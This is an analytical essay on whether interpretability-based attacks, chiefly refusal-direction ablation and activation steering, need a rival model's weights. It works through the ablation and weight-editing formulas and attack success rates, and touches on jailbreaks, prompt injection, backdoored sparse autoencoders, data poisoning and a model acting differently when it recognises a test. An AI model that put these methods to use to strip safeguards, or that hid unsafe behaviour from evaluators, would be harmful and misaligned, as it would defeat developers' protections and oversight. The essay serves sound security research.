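# Do interpretability and activation-steering attacks need access to a rival model's weights?

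## What an attacker can see and change in another party's model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the model as it runs. Researchers can now also edit the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, to switch off its refusals of harmful requests or change its behaviour in other ways. They publish much of this work, so a government or company that wants a competitor's model to fail can read it.

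How much a rival gains from interpretability papers depends on what it can see and change in the other party's model, and on whether it wants to use that model or break it. The edits these papers describe are made inside the model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the insides of their best models on servers they control. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, requires only an account. A rival may therefore gain less from interpretability papers than from a list of working jailbreaks.

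### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives the standard account of how they work. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token from that token's vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

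The vectors between the first step and the last are the activations. For a chosen layer, Mishra and colleagues write the activation at position $i$ as

$$r_i = F(r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta)$$

where $s_i$ is the current token, $r_{<i}$ stands for the activations at earlier positions, and $\Theta$ for the weights. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations exist only during a run and differ with every text. Someone typing into a chat window controls the tokens and nothing else in the formula.

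Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download, has about eight billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million activation values, none of which the user sees.

Activation steering adds one term to the formula:

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

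Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The tilde marks activations that steering has already changed. The weights and prompt stay the same, but later layers build on the altered sum, so a change at one layer carries through to the output. In the best-known case, a single direction is enough to turn refusal on or off. Someone has to insert the extra term while the model is running, which requires control of the software that runs it, and a text box doesn't provide that control.

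Attackers who work on internals also rely on gradients. A gradient lists, for each number in a calculation, how much the result would change if that number changed slightly. During training, developers compute gradients with respect to the weights and use them to adjust the weights. An attacker who has the finished model can instead compute gradients with respect to the input, to learn which input changes would push the model towards a wanted answer. This is harder with text than with images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. For text, the gradient is therefore only a hint about which replacements to try.

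Calculating exact gradients requires the weights, because the calculation runs backwards through every layer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a partial workaround in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. If a service returns confidence scores with its answers, an attacker can estimate the gradient by observing how the scores change as the input changes. NIST reports that recent attacks without inside access typically fool a classifier in under a thousand queries. This shows that estimation can work, but classifiers do a far simpler job than chatbots, so the figure is little guide to how many queries an attack on a language model would need.

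### Four levels of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows the usual terms from software testing. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, and grey-box access covers the many levels in between. For attacks on someone else's model, it helps to add a level above white-box.

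| Access | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send inputs and look at outputs | A subscriber to a chatbot |
| Text plus scores or a fine-tuning service | Also see token probabilities, or have the provider train a custom version | A developer who builds on a company's programming interface |
| A copy of the weights | Run, inspect and alter the copy; compute activations and gradients | Anyone who downloads Llama; a thief who takes a closed model |
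| Control of the running system | Change what the deployed model computes | The company that operates the model; an intruder on its servers |

A rival normally has text-only access to a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict even the outside evaluators who check their models for dangerous abilities to black-box queries, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes deeper access for third parties as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

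At the second level, Charnock and colleagues point out, token probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. A fine-tuning service also lets the customer change how a model behaves, but the provider does the training and keeps the result on its own machines. The customer never sees the weights, and other customers continue to use the unaltered model. OpenAI will restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, according to a notice dated May 7, 2026.

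An attacker who has a copy of a model's weights can see everything inside the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the Llama and DeepSeek families as typical cases, because their makers publish the weights. Such models are called open-weight, while a closed model is available only as a service from its owner.

Whoever operates a model normally controls the running system. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered its own Claude 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, unsafe behaviour increased, and one steering vector produced misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. Anthropic could do this because it had both the weights and the machines, which an outsider does not have.

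The last two levels in the table are read access, which lets someone inspect a model's internals, and write access, which lets them change those internals in the running copy. The term "white-box" tends to obscure this distinction. A researcher who downloads Llama has both kinds of access because they run the copy they downloaded, and most of the literature developed with that researcher in mind. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for instance, defines the white-box attacker as someone with comprehensive knowledge of the model and unrestricted access to its operating environment. A thief who copies a closed model gains that knowledge but not access to the environment where its owner runs it.

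NIST's taxonomy for predictive systems treats what attackers know and what they control as separate dimensions. It lists altering the model's parameters, altering its source code and sending it queries as separate capabilities. NIST adds that attackers who cannot modify the parameters or source code may still mount stronger attacks if they can see them. Conversely, *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack that lets an attacker alter a running model's stored weights without knowing their values.

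A person can steer a model without having a copy of its weights, as long as a machine holds them and its operator is willing to carry out the edit. Casper and colleagues propose a similar arrangement as a safeguard for audits. Under this "de facto white-box access", auditors can run any analysis they like on a model through an interface that stops them from copying its parameters.

### Using a copy and breaking the original

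An adversary who targets another party's model may want to use it or make it fail. US law distinguishes these two aims. In December 2025 Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries". The agency is to look for points in the AI supply chain and life cycle where access would help an adversary advance its own AI or give it a way to compromise other people's systems (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

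This kind of sabotage is called counter-AI, which means action intended to defeat, mislead or degrade an adversary's AI systems. Congress used a somewhat wider definition in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's copy, the term covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert its "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition does not depend on access to weights, so it covers someone who learns to manipulate a chatbot by typing prompts as well as someone who studies a stolen copy of the model. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has also run a foresight study of how adversaries might counter AI-enabled capabilities and what that would mean for NATO.

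Someone who steals a closed model's weights and has enough hardware can immediately run the model, remove its refusals and use it for tasks its developer forbids. Published steering methods help with this because the thief can read and edit the copy. The copy has no connection to the owner's servers, so these edits don't affect the original model or the owner's customers.

To make the original misbehave, the thief also needs a channel into it, and the easiest is text. The thief can use the copy to work out an input, testing in private for as long as it takes, and then get the live system to process that input. If the thief types it into an account, the live system misbehaves in the thief's own session, which may yield a forbidden answer but does not directly harm anyone else. Most jailbreaks are like this, and they are closer to unauthorised use than to sabotage. To disturb someone else's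 session, the thief has to place the text in material that the system processes on that person's behalf, such as a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection. In both cases the thief can send the live system only tokens and cannot add a steering vector to its activations.

An attacker can also tamper with the system itself through an interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on network that researchers insert into a model to break its activations down into more readable features. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found that altered autoencoders could make three open-weight models insert a chosen, harmless line into the code they wrote, without any change to the models' own weights. They note that earlier steering attacks generally needed direct access to the hidden states or to the process that runs the model. In their attack,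 the attacker needs no access after handing over the autoencoder, but must prepare it with white-box access to the same language model, and the victim must install it. The attack is therefore a real threat to a laboratory that downloads interpretability tools from strangers, but not to a company that builds its own.

An attacker can also tamper with a model through its data, without access to its weights. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, argues that data poisoning lets an adversary reach a system through its owner's ordinary routines, by planting corrupted material where the model's developers or its retrieval tools will pick it up. Classic cyber operations usually have to get into protected systems. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the Lieber Institute's website, urges the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI covertly. Neither proposal relies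 on interpretability, so any assessment of what steering research adds to a saboteur's options should take into account the options that already existed.

### Two positions

Mishra and colleagues accept that steering can defeat safety measures when the attacker has the weights or is the developer. But they write that such demonstrations "do not automatically imply corresponding risks in closed-weight deployments", where users can only send text. A stronger claim, without the word "automatically", would be that these attacks are harmless to closed systems because they need the weights, which closed systems do not release. If that is true, a developer of closed models has no reason to be alarmed by new steering results.

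Even if steering requires access to a model's internals, that requirement may not protect anyone for long. Weights can leak or be stolen, and an owner may publish them or may have built a product on a model that anyone can download. A rival may also imitate a private model. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes querying the model repeatedly, collecting its answers and training a separate model on them until it behaves like the original. Attackers can also use transfer, preparing an input on one model and using it on another. NIST describes attackers who train a substitute model for this purpose, and Casper and colleagues list transfer among the techniques available to someone with only query access to the target.

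An attacker who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy. Downloading public weights also gives an exact copy if the owner runs the model unmodified, or a closely related model if the owner has trained it further. Training a model to imitate the target produces one that behaves like it but may work quite differently inside. None of these routes lets the attacker change the live system, so a saboteur who cannot tamper with it has to rely on attacks developed on the copy also working on the original. Much therefore depends on whether an attacker can use what the copy's internals reveal to write text that works on the original, and whether that text works any better than the jailbreaks people already find without seeing inside a model.

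## Experiments with the weights in hand

The debate about steering attacks largely began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each model they found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal, which they could remove or add without retraining. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

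### Finding the refusal direction

A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so it amounts to a pattern of proportions across the thousands of numbers in an activation. To find the one for refusal, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The researcher records the activations at the end of each request, just before the answer starts, then averages each group and subtracts:

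$$r = \operatorname{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \operatorname{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

Averaging removes most of the differences in topic and wording between individual requests, so $r$ mainly captures what the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, which points in the same direction and has length 1.

Each layer and token position gives a different $r$, so there are dozens of candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them on further requests and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while changing little else.

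Computing the averages requires only read access to the activations, but testing the candidates also requires write access because the researcher has to edit the activations and see what happens.

### Removing it and adding it

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the refusal direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For example, the activation $x = (3, 1, 2)$ has a component of $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0 = 2.6$ along the refusal direction $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Subtracting 2.6 times $\hat{r}$, which is $(1.56, 2.08, 0)$, leaves $x' = (1.44, -1.08, 2)$. The component of $x'$ along $\hat{r}$ is $1.44 \times 0.6 - 1.08 \times 0.8 = 0$, so later layers receive an activation with no component in that direction. The third number is unchanged because the third entry of $\hat{r}$ is 0.

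Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in. To make a model refuse, they add $r$ to the activations at one layer. This is ordinary activation steering, and it may interest a saboteur more than the first edit, because a model that refuses harmless requests is useless to its owner. Both edits require write access to the running copy for as long as the effect is to last.

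### Making the change permanent

The same change can also go into the weights. An activation is the sum of the embedding and the layers' updates. Each contribution to the sum is the product of a weight matrix $W$ and some internal vector $u$. Suppose someone replaces each of these matrices with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

The contribution is then $W'u = Wu - (\hat{r} \cdot Wu)\,\hat{r}$, which is the ablation formula applied to the single contribution $Wu$. If no contribution has a component along $\hat{r}$, their sum can't have one either.

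In the example, suppose $(3, 1, 2)$ is the sum of $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(2, -1, 2)$, which have components of 2.2 and 0.4 along $\hat{r}$. Removing those components leaves $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$ and $(1.76, -1.32, 2)$, which add up to $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, the same result as before.

This version needs write access to the stored weights only once. Afterwards the model runs on standard software, and its users need no knowledge of interpretability. To change a rival's live system this way, an attacker would have to swap the file on the rival's servers or get the rival to install a doctored model. An intruder who can replace the weights can also do a lot of damage without knowing where the model represents refusal.

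### How well it worked

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama 2's results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. With the default system prompt, the edited 7-billion-weight model complied with 22.6% of requests and the 70-billion-weight model with 4.4%. Without it, they complied with 79.9% and 62.9%. The three Qwen models they tested complied with roughly 75% to 84% either way.

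Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and the model may still be able to follow that instruction after the edit. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this idea. In two small models, removing the safety-refusal direction did little to stop the models from following an instruction to refuse every request. However, it did stop them from following an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, which is closer to Llama 2's prompt, so the explanation is incomplete. In any case, anyone with the weights can delete the system prompt.

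The same tests included attacks that use only text. Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded 0.1% of the time on the small Llama 2 model and 28.4% on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. PAIR, which has a second language model write and revise the prompts, succeeded 7.5% and 58.0% of the time. With default prompts, the edit succeeded 22.6% and 79.2% of the time on the same two models. Having the weights therefore gave an attacker a clear advantage on these models in 2024, but both the models and the prompt attacks have changed a good deal since.

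The edit did little harm to the models' general ability. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the edited models mostly scored within about a point of the originals. However, scores fell consistently, by up to 3.5 points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics similar to those models learn to refuse.

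### Automatic selection and a stronger attack

The original method judged candidate directions partly by looking for typical refusal words at the start of an answer, which fails if a model refuses in an unusual way. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) replaced this word check with a comparison of activations. It removes each candidate direction from the activations for harmful requests and adds it to those for harmless ones. It then measures how closely each group's edited activations resemble the other group's unedited ones, and picks the candidate with the best match.

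On models with up to 72 billion weights, COSMIC did about as well as the older method, though results varied widely between models. Plain ablation never succeeded on Gemma 2 27B, while a variant that preserves the level found in harmless requests succeeded 53% of the time.

Siu and colleagues also told models to refuse everything, so that their answers didn't reveal which requests they treated as harmful. When this instruction was present only while the program chose among the candidates, ablation still succeeded on 89% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-72B. When it was also present while the researchers collected the averages, success fell to 17%. The method doesn't need informative answers, but it does need some harmful and harmless requests that produce different activations in the model. COSMIC saves the attacker manual work but requires the same access, because the program reads and edits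 activations for every candidate.

In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, an AAAI conference paper, Zhang and Sun (2026) argue that a single refusal direction mixes up two processes in the model, one that detects harm and one that carries out the refusal. They estimate a direction for each and suppress both while the model runs. On the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, this produced harmful answers to as many as 97.88% of the requests in AdvBench, another public collection. Suppressing either direction alone produced harmful answers to at most 20%.

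Zhang and Sun also report 91.8% on HarmBench for this model, against 22.6% for directional ablation. Much of that gap comes from the system prompt. With a simplified prompt, the figures are 93.0% and 79.9%, and on Qwen 7B, with its official prompt, they are 83.4% and 79.2%. Zhang and Sun took the directional ablation scores from earlier publications, so differences in judging may account for some of the remaining gap. Their own attacks were on models with between 3 and 8 billion weights.

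The paper states that its attacker has the full weights, can record activations at any layer and can steer the model in real time. It counts as an advantage that the attack leaves the prompt unchanged, so filters that look for suspicious inputs won't catch it. This hardly matters to someone running a private copy, who has no one else's filter to evade.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) questioned whether only one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found such regions, which they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

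If refusal occupies several dimensions, removing several directions might work better than removing one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that it can. On Qwen2.5 7B, removing the standard single direction gave an attack success rate of 65%, and removing five directions found by a newer method gave 96%. On the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the rate rose from 80% to 94%, but removing random directions also made that model more compliant, so some of the gain may come from general damage to the model.

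Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, obtained more mixed results on five open-weight models. They repeatedly found and removed a direction separating harmful from harmless requests. Removing all the directions they found suppressed refusal less well than removing the single average difference. Pushing the activations to the harmless side worked about as well as the original method. So even if there are several directions, an attacker does not necessarily have to remove them all.

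How well a single direction controls refusals also depends on the type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in several non-safety groups. Wang and colleagues likewise found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals, while even five did not reliably control refusals in general.

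The dispute over how models represent refusal is far from settled, but it matters less to an attacker who has a copy of the model. The attacker can already remove most of the refusals they care about using one direction, and can sometimes remove some of the rest using a few more.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the 2024 study are small and old by current standards. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, tried the single-direction edit on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion weights and a considerably different architecture. After they adapted the edit to that architecture, refusal fell by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven collections of harmful requests. The smallest drop is weak evidence of resistance, because the unedited model already answered about half of the requests in that collection. Removing a random direction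 instead had no effect.

The edit reduced refusals from 100% to 48% on SimpleSafetyTests, which has much material on violence, sexual content and self-harm. On MaliciousInstruct, which consists mostly of requests for illegal procedures, refusals fell from 97% to 8%. Removing up to 12 directions fitted to violence, sexual content and hate did not eliminate the remaining refusals. Shi and colleagues detected no loss of ability on four tests, though their sample was too small to rule out a drop of up to 3.7 points on one of them.

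According to the researchers, an attacker needs the weights, eight high-end graphics processors and a few hundred harmful prompts. The researchers' company had already released the edited model, so people who want it don't have to gather these themselves.

Developers might be able to make refusal harder to remove. In a case study of a model with about a billion weights, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the weakness to refusals that nearly all begin the same way. Training on more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to ablate. There is no sign yet of a general improvement. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models and found that only some of the newer ones resisted removal much better than their predecessors.

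### Why the copy matters

| Step | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Record activations and average them | Read access |
| Test candidate directions | Read and write access to a copy |
| Ablate or steer during a conversation | Write access to the running copy, throughout |
| Edit the weights | Write access to the stored weights, once |
| Use a model that someone has already edited | Text only |

Someone who has a model's weights can carry out every step in the table, and there is strong evidence that doing so removes most safety refusals. The evidence comes from several research groups and covers many model families, with sizes up to 320 billion parameters. A developer who publishes weights should assume that refusal training will not restrain a determined user.

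Interpretability is only partly to blame for that. People who hold the weights could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of compliance. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a chat model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for under $200. They also cite an attack through a provider's fine-tuning service that needed only ten examples and no access to the weights. Arditi and colleagues argued on similar grounds that their edit did not much change the risk of releasing a model. The edit differs from fine-tuning mainly in that it needs no training and leaves the rest of the model largely intact.

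Drawing conclusions about a model on someone else's servers is much harder. Arditi and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to proprietary models. The GLM result makes it less likely that size alone protects them, and Anthropic's steering of its own Claude 4.5 shows that this kind of edit can also work inside a closed model. It would be surprising if refusal in closed models were immune. But an outsider still can't make the edit without access to the model's internals.

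A direction taken from a different model would not fit even if the outsider could apply it. The direction is defined in that model's internal coordinates, and a separately trained model arranges its activations differently, often in vectors with a different number of dimensions. The published method can be reused on other models, but the direction has to be measured again in each one.

The success rates above therefore apply to attackers who already have full access. Zhang and Sun's 97.88% is not an estimate of the chance of breaking a closed chatbot, and it is not comparable to the success rate of a jailbreak typed into one. The refusal direction is useful to a rival who can only type prompts if some prompt can push the model into a similar internal state, or if knowing the direction makes an effective prompt easier to find.

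## Whether any prompt can do what steering does

Mishra and colleagues proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, no prompt can put a model into exactly the same internal state as a steering vector does. They take this to mean that a model can be easy to steer and still hard to break with prompts alone. But the proof covers only exact internal states, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that makes the model write the same thing, which is all an attacker cares about.

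### Why no prompt reaches a steered state

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 16 billion two-token prompts and 2 quadrillion three-token prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations there. The space of activations is continuous, so a point picked from it at random has zero probability of matching any of them.

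That isn't yet a proof, because a steered activation is one the model computed, shifted by a vector, rather than a random point. Whole numbers, for example, take up no length on the number line, so a number picked at random is almost never whole, but adding 1 to a whole number always gives another whole number. If the activations that prompts can produce formed a similarly regular pattern, steering could move one prompt's activation exactly onto another's.

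To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier theorem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. For prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights:

$$h(\Theta) = \lVert r(s;\Theta) - r(s';\Theta) \rVert^2$$

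The prompts collide when $h$ is zero. If the model's components are smooth enough, $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, by hand, one set of weights that separates the two prompts. Developers start training from random weights, so the probability of starting at a collision is zero. It stays zero during training because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one without.

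Mishra and colleagues replace $h$ with the squared distance between a steered activation $\tilde{r}_i$ and the ordinary activation $r'_k$ that some other prompt produces:

$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert \tilde{r}_i - r'_k \rVert^2$$

The function $g$ is also real-analytic. When $v$ is zero, $g$ reduces to $h$, which isn't zero everywhere, so $g$ isn't either. A randomly drawn steering vector therefore has zero probability of landing on a reachable point. Because the number of prompt pairs is finite, the result holds for all of them at once.

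In practice, the vector is usually a difference between two average activations, so it depends on the weights and can no longer be set to zero. Mishra and colleagues instead construct weights for which $g$ is positive. They assume that each average comes from a set of at least two prompts, that the prompts vary in length, and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. The last assumption is stricter than it looks, because chat models wrap every prompt in the same template tokens. The template is probably harmless, since tokens that both sets share tend to cancel in the subtraction.

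An adversary could also choose the vector to equal the difference between the current activation and the one another prompt would produce. The steered activation would then match the other prompt's at that position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two almost surely differ at the next one. For the same vector to reproduce another prompt's activations through a whole answer, a coincidence with zero probability would have to occur at every token.

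"Almost surely" refers to the random starting weights. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The proof also treats activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, while computers round them. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover quantization, which is coarse rounding to save memory. Even ordinary 16-bit storage undermines the counting argument. A vector of 4,096 such numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, and there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that. Llama 3.1 accepts much longer prompts, so some of them must share a last-token activation. Finding a useful collision on purpose would be hopeless, and Nikolaou and colleagues found none in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. On a real computer, though, the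 claim depends on such collisions being very unlikely, because the theorem no longer rules them out.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, none with much more than a billion weights. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with 10 test prompts for each.

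Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover text from activations. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token each time, it mostly reproduced the original request, and the model responded as it normally would.

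They read this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way no other prompt can imitate. It is equally a sign that the distance between activations is a poor guide to behaviour, because the closest match to the steered state was usually the original request, which the model refuses without steering but complies with when steered.

SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The distance also rose in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues concluded that example-filled prompts and steering overcome refusal by different means.

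They tried several other ways of producing a match, including an automatic prompt optimiser, but none worked. In one test, they told the small Llama model to copy a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match. Copying gives an attacker nothing new, but the test shows that identical text can come from different internal states.

### A text-only attack next to steering

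To show that the two kinds of weakness can come apart, Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a very simple attack that uses only text. It gets the model to open its answer as though it had already agreed to help. They ran both on 572 harmful requests and recorded the share that succeeded:

| Model | Steering | Text-only attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 99.0% | 99.3% | 49.8% |
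| Gemma 3 1B | 100% | 77.4% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 99.7% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.0% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 92.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 91.0% | 0% | 0% |

On most of these models, steering had little advantage over a simple text attack that needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of interpretability. The exception is the model in the last row, which its developers had trained to behave safely even when its activations were disturbed. The text attack failed every time on that model, while steering succeeded on 91% of requests.

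These figures come from a crude test that counts any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success, even though a model can avoid those phrases without helping. When one of the example-filled prompts included a request for a program to break into a secure network, the Llama model offered a social media program to promote a secure network. That answer isn't a refusal, but it wouldn't help a hacker. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, compared this kind of test with a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, using another small model, Gemma 2 2B. Steering produced answers without refusal phrases to 18 of 22 harmful requests, but the classifier classified only 11 answers as harmful.

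The scores of 92.8% and 99.0% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B therefore measure how rarely it refused, and may greatly overstate how often it helped. The zero for the adversarially trained version is more trustworthy, because this kind of scoring usually errs by counting too many successes. But it covers only one simple attack, and a better prompt might have worked.

### The same behaviour from a different state

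Mishra and colleagues write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This is true only if behaviour means the exact sequence of internal states. If it means answering a request that the model should refuse, their own text attack is a counterexample on six of the seven models.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is greater than 1. In the earlier example of directional ablation, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation was $(3, 1, 2)$. If a request produces that activation, the component is 2.6, so the model refuses. Ablation changes the activation to $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, where the component is 0, so the model answers.

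Suppose also that no prompt produces exactly $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$. An attacker rewords the request, and the new wording produces $(1, -0.5, 7)$. Its component along $\hat{r}$ is $1 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, which is below 1, so the model answers. The attacker didn't need to reach $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, because any point on the answering side of the threshold would do, and that side is half of the space.

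The example also explains why the distances grew in the experiment with example-filled prompts. The original prompt's activation is 2.6 away from the ablated one. The reworded prompt's activation is about 5.1 away, almost twice as far, yet the model answers the reworded prompt and not the original. Nearly all of the extra distance is in the third number, which has no effect on refusal in this model. Mishra and colleagues measured distance across the whole activation, so their figures include everything that a long run of examples changes, such as topic and style. Measuring only along the refusal direction would have better tested whether the two attacks work differently.

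*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations align less with the refusal direction when it processes jailbreak prompts, which is evidence that text can move a model along that direction. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether position along such a direction predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds. They ran the same jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B under six system prompts, and used the last activation before each answer to find a direction that separates successes from failures. Given one success and one failure, position along this direction identified the success about 97% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when they applied the direction to a different collection of system prompts.

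A threshold would produce roughly that result. But the evidence comes from one model and one attack, and Park and colleagues don't claim that the position causes the outcome. They also fitted their line to successes and failures, so it may differ from the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed.

A single cut-off is too simple for a real model. Several groups have found more than one direction involved in refusal, and *TERM* (2026) maps jailbroken states in Llama 3.1 8B to several regions that overlap with those of harmless prompts. The map is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort the true arrangement. If the map is roughly right, an attacker can aim for any of several regions, and none of them has to match the state that steering produces.

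### How closely text can imitate steering

Akar's thesis is the most direct test of whether text can replace a steering vector. A program searched for short strings that brought a model's activations as close as possible to the steered ones. This approach is similar to Subspace Rerouting, an earlier method of finding inputs that imitate steering. The search required the model's weights, but anyone could then type the resulting string without them.

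One vector made models answer English questions in German. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with it produced German answers to 27 of 30 questions, and the prompt strings produced them for 26. The activations never matched exactly, as the theorem predicts, but this made little difference to how often the model answered in German.

The vector against refusal was harder to imitate. On the same model, the stricter classifier found harmful answers to 6 of 22 requests with the strings and 11 with steering. When Akar checked only for refusal phrases, the strings succeeded on 20 requests and steering on 18. So the strings removed the refusals but often failed to produce real help. Aiming for the steered state wasn't clearly better than an older kind of search that only tries to make the model start its answer agreeably. The older search succeeded on 3 of 22 requests on Gemma 2 2B and 11 on Qwen3 1.7B, where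 Akar's strings succeeded on 9. With so few requests, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Akar added the vector only at the template tokens just before the answer, whereas Mishra and colleagues steer at every token. This difference may not make Akar's comparison much easier, because Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found across four models and five tasks that steering for a short span at the start, sometimes for a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. The text already written helps keep the rest of the answer consistent with it. The proof that prompted and steered activations soon diverge is therefore less of an obstacle than it appears, since a prompt that imitates steering may not need to match the steered activations beyond the first few tokens.

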